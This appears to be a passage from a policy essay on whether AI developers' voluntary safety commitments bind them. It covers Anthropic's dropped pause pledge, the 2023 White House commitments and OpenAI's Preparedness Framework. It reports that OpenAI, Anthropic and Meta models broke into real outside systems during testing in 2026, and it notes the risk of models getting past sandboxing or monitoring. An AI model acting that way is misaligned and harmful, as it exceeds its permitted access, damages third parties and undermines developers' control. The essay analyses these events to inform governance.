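Hardly any of these people think that Anthropic should have kept the pause commitment merely because it had made it. Mowshowitz explicitly rejects that view. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still answer for breaking them. This is very close to Owens's view that someone can wrong another person by doing what she ought to do. So Karnofsky's strongest arguments, about the harm Anthropic might do by pausing alone, don't answer the charge that it broke a commitment. They show at most that, if it had made a commitment, it had good reason to break it.

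### Had anyone foreseen that rivals would carry on?

People who designed these policies had discussed the possibility that competitors might refuse to pause, which makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that its commitment rested on an assumption that proved false. In 2023, METR suggested that a developer might write in some flexibility for a case where others pressed ahead dangerously. METR said the developer should first exhaust its other options, including campaigning for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was going ahead and that this was no longer safe.

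In a 2024 paper on if-then commitments, Karnofsky similarly suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause. It would let a developer stop following them if a competitor that did not follow them was close to building more capable models. Anthropic's policy had a clause about rivals from the start, though it was very narrow at first.

Anthropic had therefore foreseen rivals' conduct and provided for it. If treaty rules applied to companies, Anthropic could not rely on a fundamental change of circumstances, because that defence requires a change the parties did not foresee. Nor could it easily claim an unspoken condition, since it had written a condition down. The written exception applied only when another developer had passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the exception did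 not yet excuse it. Mowshowitz points out that the new policy goes further than the old exception, because it allows Anthropic to reach a dangerous threshold *before* anyone else.

Anthropic could have waited until a rival did something reckless and then invoked the exception. Karnofsky considered this but decided against it, because he feared other developers would conclude that they could scrap such commitments whenever they became inconvenient without alarming anyone. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic would have been tempted to claim that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They think it was better to drop the commitment openly and explain why, as the company did. Even Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had a model that required a pause.

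The real surprise seems to have been how hard it is to tell whether a model is dangerous. Karnofsky says that the early proposals overestimated how much tests would reveal. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher. But it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. That could justify changing the tests or the thresholds, but it is a weaker reason for giving up the pause, just as the neighbour has more reason to ring the vet if she finds it hard to tell whether the dog is ill.

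### A consensualist verdict

A consensualist can make a strong case from the policy's text that Anthropic broke no commitment. People who accepted the policy accepted all of it, including the company's power to revise it. They knew, or could easily have found out, that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if its rivals were careless. The board approved the new version, and the company published it with its reasons. Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz identifies a pause that Anthropic owed before 24 February 2026 and failed to make. On this account, the commitment bound the company until that date and then ended, much as Paula's obligation to John ends when she tells him it has.

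The verdict changes if the agreement includes what Anthropic's employees said about the text. Barnett holds people to the meaning their words publicly convey, and the employees who spoke of being tied to the mast conveyed a firmer commitment than "this is our policy until we change it". Their listeners could reasonably have thought the power to amend the policy was for repairing it, for instance by replacing a bad test. Mowshowitz says the first version described a higher bar for altering commitments than the one Anthropic applied. If the parties understood the amendment power as a power to repair, it did not cover removing the pause altogether, and Anthropic broke its commitment by doing so.

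A consensualist would still have to ask whether those employees could commit the company. Only someone with suitable authority can bind a state by unilateral declaration, and a senior researcher arguing online doesn't have a foreign minister's authority. But outsiders have little to go on except the company's documents and what its staff say about them. If Anthropic was content for people to believe its employees, it is awkward for it to rely later on the document's qualifications. Bagchi's account of consent fits this dispute well, since the company remembers the document while its critics remember what employees said.

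Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, and it explained its changes publicly, as they require. But its new policy allows it to go ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, if it can argue that its own contribution is relatively small. Whether this is compatible with the Seoul thresholds depends on whether they concern a developer's own models or the state of the world, and on how much change is permitted by the clause allowing approaches to evolve. The signatories do not seem to have settled either question.

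### A commitmentarian verdict

For a commitmentarian, the case against Anthropic is simpler and rests on the policy's purpose. Anthropic described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The clearest case it covers is a developer that has such a model, lacks the safeguards and badly wants to go ahead because a competitor is catching up. If the policy prohibited anything, it prohibited going ahead then, but the new version may permit it if the developer reports candidly. Reading the amendment clause to allow the company to remove this central prohibition would make the rest of the policy pointless.

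Karnofsky replies that he and METR wanted such policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause without regulation was never a core goal. If he is right, the new version may be more faithful to the policy's purpose than the old one, because its goals are achievable and its reports less distorted. A commitmentarian who accepted this could conclude that Anthropic had kept its commitment by changing its policy.

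Karnofsky is a good source on what he intended, but he was not at Anthropic in 2023, and on Rubenfeld's account even the makers' opinions don't settle what a commitment covers. According to Mowshowitz, many people who worried about AI saw the policies as a compromise in which companies could carry on for now because they had agreed to stop under stated conditions. Without that agreement, these people might have opposed the companies much harder. The wording of the commitment in version 2.2 fits their view better than Karnofsky's, because it mainly sets out what Anthropic will not do and doesn't mention testing ideas for regulators.

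Anthropic may still have been free to withdraw the pledge. Rubenfeld forbids judges to abandon a paradigm case, but he allows the people to amend their constitution. Anthropic changed the wording of its pledge rather than claiming that the old wording permitted dangerous models. A commitmentarian who wants to call this a breach has to explain why the board's power resembles a judge's power to interpret more than a people's power to amend. She could reply that the board was changing a rule meant to protect outsiders, who had no vote. That is a good moral argument, but it depends on the commitment having been made to those outsiders, or at least for their protection in a way that limited the board.

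Consensualists and commitmentarians therefore both need to settle what Anthropic committed to before they can say whether the commitment persisted. If Anthropic undertook only to follow whatever version was in force, it kept its word. If it undertook to pause unless a rival forced it to continue, it withdrew before that condition was met. If it undertook to keep its own models safe whatever anyone else did, it abandoned that commitment. The text best supports the first reading, while what employees said supports the stricter two. Consensualists and commitmentarians can each reach the verdict that matches the reading they start from.

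One complaint against Anthropic doesn't depend on this question. Thomas says that from January 2025, staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy. In May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still described the policy as a public commitment. Mowshowitz was told that the board approved the change only "very recently", so the company had not already decided in secret. But some of its people knew for a year that the pause commitment might be dropped, while outsiders were still being told it was firm. Williams and Freund, who largely accept the company's reasons, say that it gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. On Scanlon's weaker principles, Anthropic probably owed those outsiders an earlier warning, even if it was entitled to change the policy.

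### Pausing without a pledge

In November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Delaying releases until safeguards are ready is part of what the old policy would have required, but the company kept developing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow it down and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely.

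Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. Whether he must depends on how long this pause lasts and how much business the company loses. Such a pause would be good evidence that Anthropic's leaders take the danger seriously and can act on it without a rule forcing them to, but it would not show that they were free to drop the rule. If the neighbour announces on day two that she no longer considers herself bound, then walks the dog on day three because she is fond of it, the dog is fine, but its owner has spent a day depending on her fondness when he thought he had her promise.

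## What do developers' commitments require in cases they do not mention?

Anthropic's old policy plainly covered the case that people argued about. Developers have also met cases that their commitments don't mention, and it is hard to tell how far those commitments extend. This difficulty arises with both the list that companies agreed with the White House in 2023 and the frameworks in force in the summer of 2026, when models under test got into other organisations' systems.

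### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous abilities (red-teaming), report publicly on what new models can do, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

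A scope clause limits every commitment that mentions particular models. The July text, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces, limits these commitments to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and names GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models at that frontier. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares a new model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", so a company far behind GPT-4 would still have to test a new model more powerful than its own best.

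Both texts also say that the companies intend the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This partly settles in advance whether the commitments persist, but it doesn't specify whose regulations count, so a company might argue that a European law had ended its commitments in America. A change of president alone would not meet the condition, because it is not a new regulation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the commitments outlived Biden's executive order on AI, which the government rescinded.

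### A small model that proves dangerous

Suppose a company trains a small model on biology papers, and it gives better help with making a weapon than any general-purpose model. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out within days of the July announcement that the commitments did not apply to models no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently not to narrow-purpose systems either. The small model would therefore seem to fall outside the commitments because it isn't "overall more powerful", even though it may be the most dangerous model on the market.

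Whether the July 2023 commitments cover a weaker general-purpose model depends on what "current" means. If it means the frontier of July 2023, many modest models released since then are in scope because they are better than GPT-4. If it means the frontier when each model is released, a company whose models never surpass that frontier never has a model in scope. The International Court of Justice gave "commerce" in a perpetual treaty about a river its present meaning, and "current" might be read the same way in a document with no fixed end date. But the clause also lists models by name, which suggests that its drafters had the July 2023 frontier in mind.

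A consensualist will say that the companies left the biology model out of their commitments. They may have assumed that weaker models were safe because people had already been using similar ones, and that assumption would be false here. But a false assumption doesn't add a new term to a commitment, just as the neighbour's assumption that the dog would stay well doesn't determine who pays the vet.

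Even so, the text gives the consensualist some support. The scope clause applies only "where commitments mention particular models", and the companies also agreed to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities, without limiting this to any class of model. A company that discovered dangerous capabilities in its biology model would therefore have some duty to tell others, even though the commitments did not require it to look for them.

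### A model that stays inside the company

Now suppose that the model is the most powerful in the world, but the company uses it only for its own research. The detailed red-teaming commitment covers "major public releases" and the reporting commitment also covers public releases, but the commitment on weights expressly covers *unreleased* models. The company has therefore agreed to protect the model from theft, but it is unclear whether it has agreed to investigate what the model might do.

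The opening line on red-teaming is broader because it refers to testing "models or systems" without mentioning release. A strict reader would treat it as a heading that the next paragraph explains, while a generous reader would treat it as a separate commitment.

Even for a released model, the companies did not say what they would do about a bad test result. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, observe that the July text doesn't explain how red-teaming should affect the decision to release, although it is natural to assume that it would. A consensualist can rely on that assumption to say that a company may not simply ignore its tests, but he can't derive from it a rule about how bad a result must be before the company holds the model back.

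The commitmentarian starts from a paradigm case, which might be a company that sells a powerful new model without checking whether it helps people make biological weapons. This case suggests the principle that nobody should give the public a dangerous ability without first checking for it. The principle covers the small biology model, whose buyers could do the same harm, but not the model that stays inside the company.

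The commitment on weights suggests a different candidate, a company so careless that someone steals its unreleased model. The principle might then be that a developer must keep a powerful model under control from the day it exists. This principle covers the internal model and would probably require the company to test it, since it is hard to control a model without knowing what it can do. But it helps little with the biology model, which the company intends to sell.

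A commitmentarian could accept both paradigm cases and both rules and still be constrained by the scope clause. Rubenfeld's method disregards limits that the makers of a commitment merely believed it had. But the companies wrote this limit down, and may have signed only because of it, like the man who agreed to stop drinking on condition that he could keep his cider. She can use the purpose of the commitments to interpret "current" or the line about red-teaming, but using it to delete the clause would give the companies a commitment they had declined to make.

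The consensualist holds developers only to what the clause says, which puts people outside the company at risk. On this view, a developer can release a dangerous specialist model untested, or run its strongest model in private for years, and still have kept every commitment it made to the White House.

### What sixteen companies had to do to pass

Anyone who wants to know whether companies kept these commitments has to decide what the commitments required. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoting words from the text, and scored each of the 16 companies one or zero on every indicator. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company independently, and the whole team then discussed the disagreements.

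The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against about 45 for the eight that signed in September. A zero doesn't show that a company broke a commitment, because it may have done the work without publishing evidence, and only the reporting commitment required it to publish.

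The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about three-quarters. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to doubt about how it applied to each company. They had to settle what some very general phrases demanded:

| What the companies undertook | What the scorers required | Companies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Empowering trust and safety teams | A named team with enough resources or authority to deal with risks | 2 |
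| Sharing information with governments | A lasting arrangement to share non-public information, mainly for safety | 2 |
| Protecting children | Practical steps, such as working with a child-protection organisation | 11 |
| Helping citizens understand AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact | A lasting initiative that covers all four | 0 |

These requirements are sensible, but a company could reasonably say that it had agreed to something else. OpenAI and Microsoft launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the scorers gave OpenAI no credit for it because the fund was meant to improve understanding of what AI can do, not of its nature, limitations or impact. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because of its partnerships, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The scorers read the phrase about education strictly and the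 one about children leniently, and the text allows both readings.

For one commitment, the scorers required more than the wording does. The companies agreed to offer rewards for reporting weaknesses in their models "or" to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty schemes. The scorers treated these as two separate indicators. Adobe had extended its existing scheme, which seems to be all the sentence requires, but it got only half marks, as did four other companies. If either course is enough, the average score on this commitment rises from 34 to 50 per cent.

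The scorers also had to decide how to treat companies to which a commitment hardly applied. Anthropic made no models that generate audio or images, so they gave it full marks for labelling such content. Palantir, a data-analysis company that the scorers did not regard as a developer of frontier models, got full marks for protecting model weights in the detailed results, but the study's summary lists it among eleven companies that scored zero. This seems to be why the average for that commitment is 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another.

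The scorers say they considered the goals behind the commitments while staying close to the wording, which is roughly what a moderate commitmentarian would do. This was probably unavoidable, because the commitments contain so few tests of compliance that a consensualist who refused to add any would have had to leave many scores blank.

### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during testing. Over the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

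Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then let the work resume piece by piece under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

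OpenAI had a separate worry about Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the break-in. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of danger in OpenAI's safety framework. It confirmed this on 1 September. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

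### Did the frameworks require the pauses?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches "High" if it could, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and "Critical" if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

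Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause development once a model reaches the threshold. That is broadly right about Astra, but the commitment's wording gives OpenAI two ways to argue that it did not have to pause in August. First, the halt lasts only until the company has *specified* adequate safeguards. If OpenAI had specified them in advance, it would not have to halt at all, although it would still need safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development. Second, until 1 September, OpenAI had said only that Astra *might* be Critical. The second argument is weak, because a developer that waited for certainty could keep training a dangerous model for as long as its tests were inconclusive.

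The threshold rule did not require OpenAI to pause work on its other models, because the rule is triggered by what a model can do and not by a break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra was the first model the company placed at the Critical level, so the models that got into Hugging Face had not officially reached it. At the High level, the framework does require safeguards against a misbehaving model before "large-scale internal deployment", but it is unclear from that phrase whether a big test counts as deployment.

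The dates also suggest that the threshold was not the only reason for the pause. If the two weeks had ended by 18 August, as OpenAI's past tense implies, the pause began before the company reached its first conclusion about Astra. OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra as reasons for slowing down, but told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

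OpenAI therefore seems to have gone beyond its framework by pausing work on models below the Critical level. With Astra, it may have done less than "halt further development" suggests, because some training and testing continued under the new controls. That was consistent with the framework if those controls amounted to the Critical safeguards OpenAI had to specify. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and it began to rewrite the document, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

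Anthropic probably also did more than the narrow pause commitment remaining in its policy required, because that commitment concerns models that could take over or greatly speed up AI research, not break-ins. Anthropic's other security commitments may still have required some of the repairs it made in the meantime.

If OpenAI now paused after every such incident, people might come to read its framework as requiring this, much as Nicaragua's long tolerance of tour boats helped to establish what its treaty allowed. But a single pause is very little practice, and OpenAI described it as time it "wanted to take", which suggests that it saw the pause as a choice.

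### Could OpenAI have carried on?

A consensualist would say that OpenAI agreed to halt training at a certain level of ability, not in response to a break-in. The framework also concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A break-in at one technology company falls far short of that.

OpenAI still had to stop its models from attacking Hugging Face, because people may not damage other people's systems, regardless of what they have promised. The consensualist can add that everyone who asked developers to test their models for hacking ability tacitly assumed the tests would not involve hacking anyone. That assumption is a good reason to make the tests secure before running them again, but a much weaker reason to stop training other models for two weeks.

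On this reading, the framework leaves a developer free to keep training just after it has lost control of a model, which is when many outsiders would most want it to stop. The framework's limits may also be unclear, which would weaken a reply the consensualist might give, that at least everyone knows where they are. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic complains that the High standard mostly requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" risk, which could be said of any dangerous ability. If people accept that wording but disagree about how much is sufficient, they have agreed to little.

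A commitmentarian could choose as her paradigm case an attacker who uses a model to shut down a power grid. She would then derive the rule that a developer must stop when its model becomes capable of such an attack, which is close to the framework's own rule. Her rule applies to Astra, which had attacked nobody, and lets OpenAI keep training the less capable models that got into Hugging Face.

Or she could choose a developer that keeps training a model it has failed to contain. The rule would then require developers to stop training after an escape, however capable the model is, until they have found and fixed the weakness. This rule would apply to the models that got into Hugging Face and to any others that OpenAI was training behind the same defences. It would let work on Astra continue if Astra was securely contained. OpenAI's pause covered its latest models generally, so it fits this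 rule better than the first.

The framework gives some support to both. Its thresholds measure ability, which favours the power grid. But OpenAI also warns in it that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk. OpenAI had therefore foreseen that a model might escape, and it attached safeguards to that risk but no automatic halt. So the commitmentarian can't say that OpenAI would have written a rule for this if it had thought of the possibility.

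Denning's objection that Rubenfeld gives no criteria for identifying paradigm cases is especially serious for developers' commitments. The framers of the Fourteenth Amendment were responding to black codes that already existed. OpenAI's framework was meant to prevent catastrophes that had not happened, so its central cases were forecasts, and a reader can choose among them fairly freely. The break-ins have now given developers a real case to start from. Rubenfeld allows a later event to become a paradigm case, as *Brown* nearly has, but that took decades of agreement about *Brown*. A reader in August 2026 who treated the break-ins as the central case of a document written sixteen months earlier would have been relying mostly on hindsight.

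## How can a commitment be written to survive surprises?

Much of the dispute over Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks concerns points their drafters left unclear, and clearer drafting might have prevented some of it. But anyone who writes a commitment for an uncertain future has to weigh the risk that a rigid commitment will one day require something harmful against the risk that one flexible enough to avoid this will require nothing.

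### Tying oneself to the mast

When Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, he also told them to ignore any later order to untie him. The philosopher Jon Elster used this as his main example of self-binding in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell 2025) sets out Elster's conditions for self-binding. A person binds herself if she acts now to make a later choice more likely by changing something outside her own mind. If what she wants to avoid remains as easy as before, she hasn't bound herself. Someone who is afraid of misusing his prescription pills does not bind himself by leaving them in the next room, but he may do so by asking the pharmacist to hand them out a few at a time. By this standard, a developer does not bind itself by adopting a safety framework that it can amend in an afternoon.

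A stricter commitment can put people off making it at all. In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster describes a Norwegian hospital treatment for drug users that patients entered voluntarily but could not leave for three weeks. Someone who thought an emergency might come up at work had reason to stay away, because the staff would ignore his pleas even if they were genuine. Elster also mentions a delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787 who hated paper money but refused to ban it because he could not foresee every emergency. He thought the country might have been unable to fight its recent war under such a ban.

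Elster came to doubt that nations bind themselves as Ulysses did. Many writers have thought that a people adopts a constitution to protect itself against its own unwise decisions, and Elster had once suggested something similar (Elster 2000, *Ulysses Unbound*). In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments*, he attributes his change of mind largely to his friend Jens Arup Seip, a historian, who had remarked that people in politics want to tie down others and never themselves. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. For example, after Louis XVI had massed troops around Versailles in 1789, the French assembly wrote a constitution that forbade him to bring regiments within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The assembly was binding the King, who had no part in the decision. Elster adds that usually nothing outside a society holds it to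 its constitution the way the rope held Ulysses.

A company is better placed than a nation in this respect, because courts, governments and auditors exist outside it. But Seip's remark applies to companies too, because directors who adopt a framework mostly bind their staff and successors, and some supporters of frameworks hoped governments would later impose similar rules on everyone else.

### Who decides about the gaps

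Economists study a related problem in contracts. A complete contract would provide for everything that could happen. Hart (2017) explains in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, a revised version of his Nobel lecture, that actual contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things. He imagines a power plant that is built next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for pure coal. The parties can't list every possible impurity. Ten years later, the one that matters turns out to be ash, and the mine may be within its rights to supply coal full of it. The mine can also charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive for the plant.

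In 1983, Hart and his colleague Sanford Grossman concluded that the critical question about such a contract is "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" They answered that the owner does. The power plant could therefore protect itself by buying the mine, though the mine's manager would then have less reason to look for improvements, since her new boss could take some of the gains. Hart later moved away from this theory, a change VoxEU attributes to a criticism by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. But whoever drafts a commitment still has to decide who will fill its gaps. Consensualists and commitmentarians disagree about *how* to fill them, but an interpreter from either camp can still be the wrong person to decide.

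If Hart and Grossman are right, a developer decides whatever its framework leaves open, because it owns the models. The public resembles the power plant in that it depends on the developer and can't easily go elsewhere, but it can't buy the developer. Another arrangement Hart describes may be more useful. Contracts between start-ups and investors often give the investor control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, even if the founder has broken no promise. A framework could similarly give someone outside the company the decision about a model once the model crosses a danger threshold.

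### Five devices

A drafter who can't foresee the details can at least state the commitment's purpose. An interpreter can then reason from that purpose if a new danger appears that none of the listed tests would detect. This helps commitmentarians most, but consensualists can use it too, because the parties also accepted the purpose. A stated purpose doesn't help when it is so broad that both sides can claim it, as they did when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The drafter can reduce this risk by naming a paradigm case. A developer that says it is adopting a rule mainly for the day when a competitor is about to overtake it can hardly cite competition later as a reason to drop the rule.

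An *escape clause*, like the one Karnofsky proposed for reckless competitors, suits consensualists because everyone accepts the exception in advance. But a narrow clause does not help with a surprise that nobody listed. It may make things worse, since readers will infer that the drafters considered exceptions and allowed only those listed. A broad clause can leave little of the commitment in force. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's current framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) warns that if several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, standards could fall across the industry. Each developer could point to another that had already relaxed its rules.

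Jefferson wanted constitutions to have an *expiry date* so that each generation could make its own. An expiry date also suits consensualists, because the parties have to agree again once they know more. It helps only with persistence, since a surprise that raises a question of scope can come in the first month. A party that dislikes the commitment can also wait for it to run out, which may happen during an emergency. To prevent this, the drafter can keep the old terms in force until the parties adopt new ones. A compulsory review is a milder device, but it does not guarantee much. Elster notes that Poland's constitution of 1791 provided for a review every twenty-five years but was in force for only two years.

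Both views can support a fixed procedure for amending a commitment. The consensualist likes it because the parties have agreed on how their terms may change, and the commitmentarian because it prevents an interpreter from amending the commitment while claiming to apply it. In Norway, one parliament must propose a constitutional amendment and a later one must adopt it. Many countries forbid constitutional amendments during a state of emergency. A developer could require ninety days' public notice before any amendment, and bar itself from weakening a rule while one of its models is close to the threshold.

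An amendment procedure that is too easy to follow achieves little. When India's Supreme Court struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution. Elster thinks these amendments complied with the constitution but violated constitutionalism, which in his view requires constitutional change to be slow. A developer that can change its amendment procedure as easily as anything else can also get round it, by first changing the procedure and then the commitment. Canada's constitution prevents this by requiring unanimity to change the amendment procedure.

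The remaining device is *release by an outside party*. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, they can follow the instructions he gave before he heard the song, but if the ship caught fire, they ought to untie him. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a similar difficulty about a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend. Suppose the drinker's child falls ill at the party and nobody else there is both sober and licensed to drive. The friend must now use her own judgement, which the drinker does not control. Rothwell replies that this loss of control is the purpose of the arrangement, and that a commitment can still be a commitment if it turns out badly. For someone who worries about surprises, the friend has an advantage over a locked box because she can distinguish an emergency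 from an excuse.

Many countries already leave decisions about the money supply to a central bank's independent board, because a fixed rule would respond badly to economic shocks and a rule that covered every possible shock would be impossibly complex. But the board may be disastrously rigid, so Elster suggests letting a large majority of the legislature dismiss it. A developer's outside party could instead be too obliging, especially if the developer chooses her, pays her and decides what she may see. The drafter also has to specify her powers. A consensualist would let her release the developer from its commitment, while a commitmentarian might also let her extend it to dangers that nobody had listed.

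### One clause, three ways

Suppose a developer starts by writing, "We will pause training if a model becomes dangerous before our safeguards are ready." This leaves open how anyone will know that the model is dangerous and what could end the pause.

A consensualist might rewrite it with exact terms, an escape clause and an expiry date:

> We will stop training any model that crosses threshold T until safeguards A and B are in place. This rule ends after two years, or earlier if a government confirms that a competitor is deploying a model above T without A and B.

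A commitmentarian might prefer to state the purpose and a paradigm case:

> We will stop training any model that we cannot keep from causing a catastrophe, whatever kind of danger it poses. We adopt this rule above all for times when a competitor is about to overtake us.

Someone who thinks Hart's question matters most might write:

> If a model crosses threshold T, or if we cannot tell whether it has, we will pause training until panel P allows us to continue. We will give ninety days' notice before amending this rule, and will not amend it during a pause.

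In the first case, a model below the threshold breaks into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. The consensualist clause does not require a pause. The commitmentarian clause might require one if the break-in shows that the developer can't contain its models. The panel clause requires one only if the break-in makes the developer doubt its own measurements.

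Now suppose the tests are inconclusive, which Karnofsky expects to be common. Under the consensualist clause, the developer can carry on because nobody has shown that the model crossed the threshold. The commitmentarian clause leaves people to argue about whether "cannot keep from causing a catastrophe" covers a danger that may not exist. The panel clause requires a pause, and a very cautious panel might let it last for years.

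If a competitor does not pause, the consensualist clause frees the developer only if a government confirms what the competitor is doing. The commitmentarian clause keeps the developer bound, which may be harmful if Karnofsky is right that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. The panel clause handles this surprise best because the panel can consider whether he is right, although the difficulty then lies in choosing the panel. The developer could give the panel some guidance by adding the commitmentarian's statement of purpose.

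### How definite are the actual frameworks?

Most real frameworks are vaguer than these clauses. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, writing for the organisation SaferAI, assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A developer that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

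Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Most also scored near zero on looking for risks nobody had yet identified, so they prepared their developers poorly for surprises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in an industry that has had little time to develop such practices. The scores also assess what developers had written, and a developer may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

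### What developers changed and what they announced

Several of those developers rewrote their frameworks in 2026. Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how well developers inform readers about such revisions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers.

A change counts as material in this study if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer must disclose, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a paragraph isn't. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If the account mentions the commitment, or its general type, but not what happened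 to it, the strict standard counts the change as unidentified and the lenient standard doesn't.

Microsoft's framework, for example, used to require a discussion of possible improvements every six months, and now requires one at least every twelve. The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but readers can't tell from this wording that the discussions may become less frequent. The change counts as identified on the lenient standard but not on the strict one.

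Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were all by xAI, which published none. The eight revisions with accounts contained 392 material changes, and the accounts did not identify 64 per cent of them on the strict standard or 30 per cent on the lenient one. Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework's binding text.

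The 75 per cent figure does not show that frameworks became weaker overall, because it leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. It also counts dropping a useless test as a weakening, though this may make nobody less safe. On the strict standard, the accounts failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings but only 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were almost equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. Developers thus seem to have been vaguer about weakenings than about strengthenings, and to have described weakenings vaguely more often than they left them out.

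Zhu also traced a change to Anthropic's policy that preceded the one in dispute. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the general pause commitment in the first version with an undertaking to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account of the revision. In version 2.2, Anthropic still promised to pause training in a narrower case, until security was adequate. It removed that promise too in February 2026. People argued about this later change, which the company had announced and explained at length.

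#### Can language models do the counting?

Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did the first round of classification, and the policies it classified included Anthropic's own. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 commitments individually, had the model repeat the full classification three times, and re-examined 249 cases where a repeat gave a different answer. Two other Claude models classified a sample of fifty. No person except Zhu checked the classifications independently, so an error Zhu shared with the models could have gone unnoticed.

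The models agreed closely on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the developer had announced it. On the second question, the two additional models' agreement with Zhu was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The re-examination also reduced the lenient figure from 53 to 30 per cent, but the strict figure only from 67 to 64. The strict figure depends on counting every commitment separately, and it falls to 49 per cent if whole sections of a framework are counted instead. There are no comparable figures for other industries, so nobody can say whether AI developers are unusually bad at this.

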